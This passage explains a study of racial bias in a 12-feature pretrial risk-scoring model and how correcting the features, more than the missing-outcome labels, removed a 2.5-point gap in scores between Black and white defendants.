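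That paper, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, examines a linear model with 12 features. Its risk scores were 2.5 points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The gap can be divided exactly between the features:

Δ = Σ Γₖβₖ

Here Γₖ is the difference in feature k between Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and βₖ is the feature's weight in the model. Suppose Black defendants are 10 percentage points more likely to have a felony conviction than comparable white defendants, and a conviction adds 8 points to the score. That feature then contributes 0.8 points to the gap. In the New York data, nearly all the features raised Black defendants' scores in this way.

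The researchers then corrected for the missing outcomes, which reduced the model's average squared error by about 12.5% but barely changed the racial gap. When they also removed the racial differences in the features, the gap disappeared and the error was still 12.1% lower than in the original model. Adjusting the features alone left only a small and statistically insignificant gap.

In the repair sense, the features were the main cause of this algorithm's bias, not the selective labels. The result also suggests there was little bias reversal to undo. Judges released 76% of white defendants and 69% of Black defendants. If they had been good at picking the safest Black defendants, correcting for the missing outcomes should have raised Black defendants' scores noticeably more than white defendants'. However, the algorithm did not use race, which could have weakened any such effect.

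The developer still bears some responsibility when features are faulty, because the repair needed no new records. But it did need each defendant's race, which raises the same legal doubts as using race to correct recidivism scores. Arnold and colleagues add that an ordinary algorithm may also be open to legal challenge, because it gives Black defendants higher scores than white defendants who would behave the same way.

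Their definition of misconduct also includes new arrests, so two groups with "the same potential for misconduct" may not behave the same way if police arrest one group more readily. But the repaired model gave similar results when they trained it only on missed court dates, which depend much less on where police patrol.
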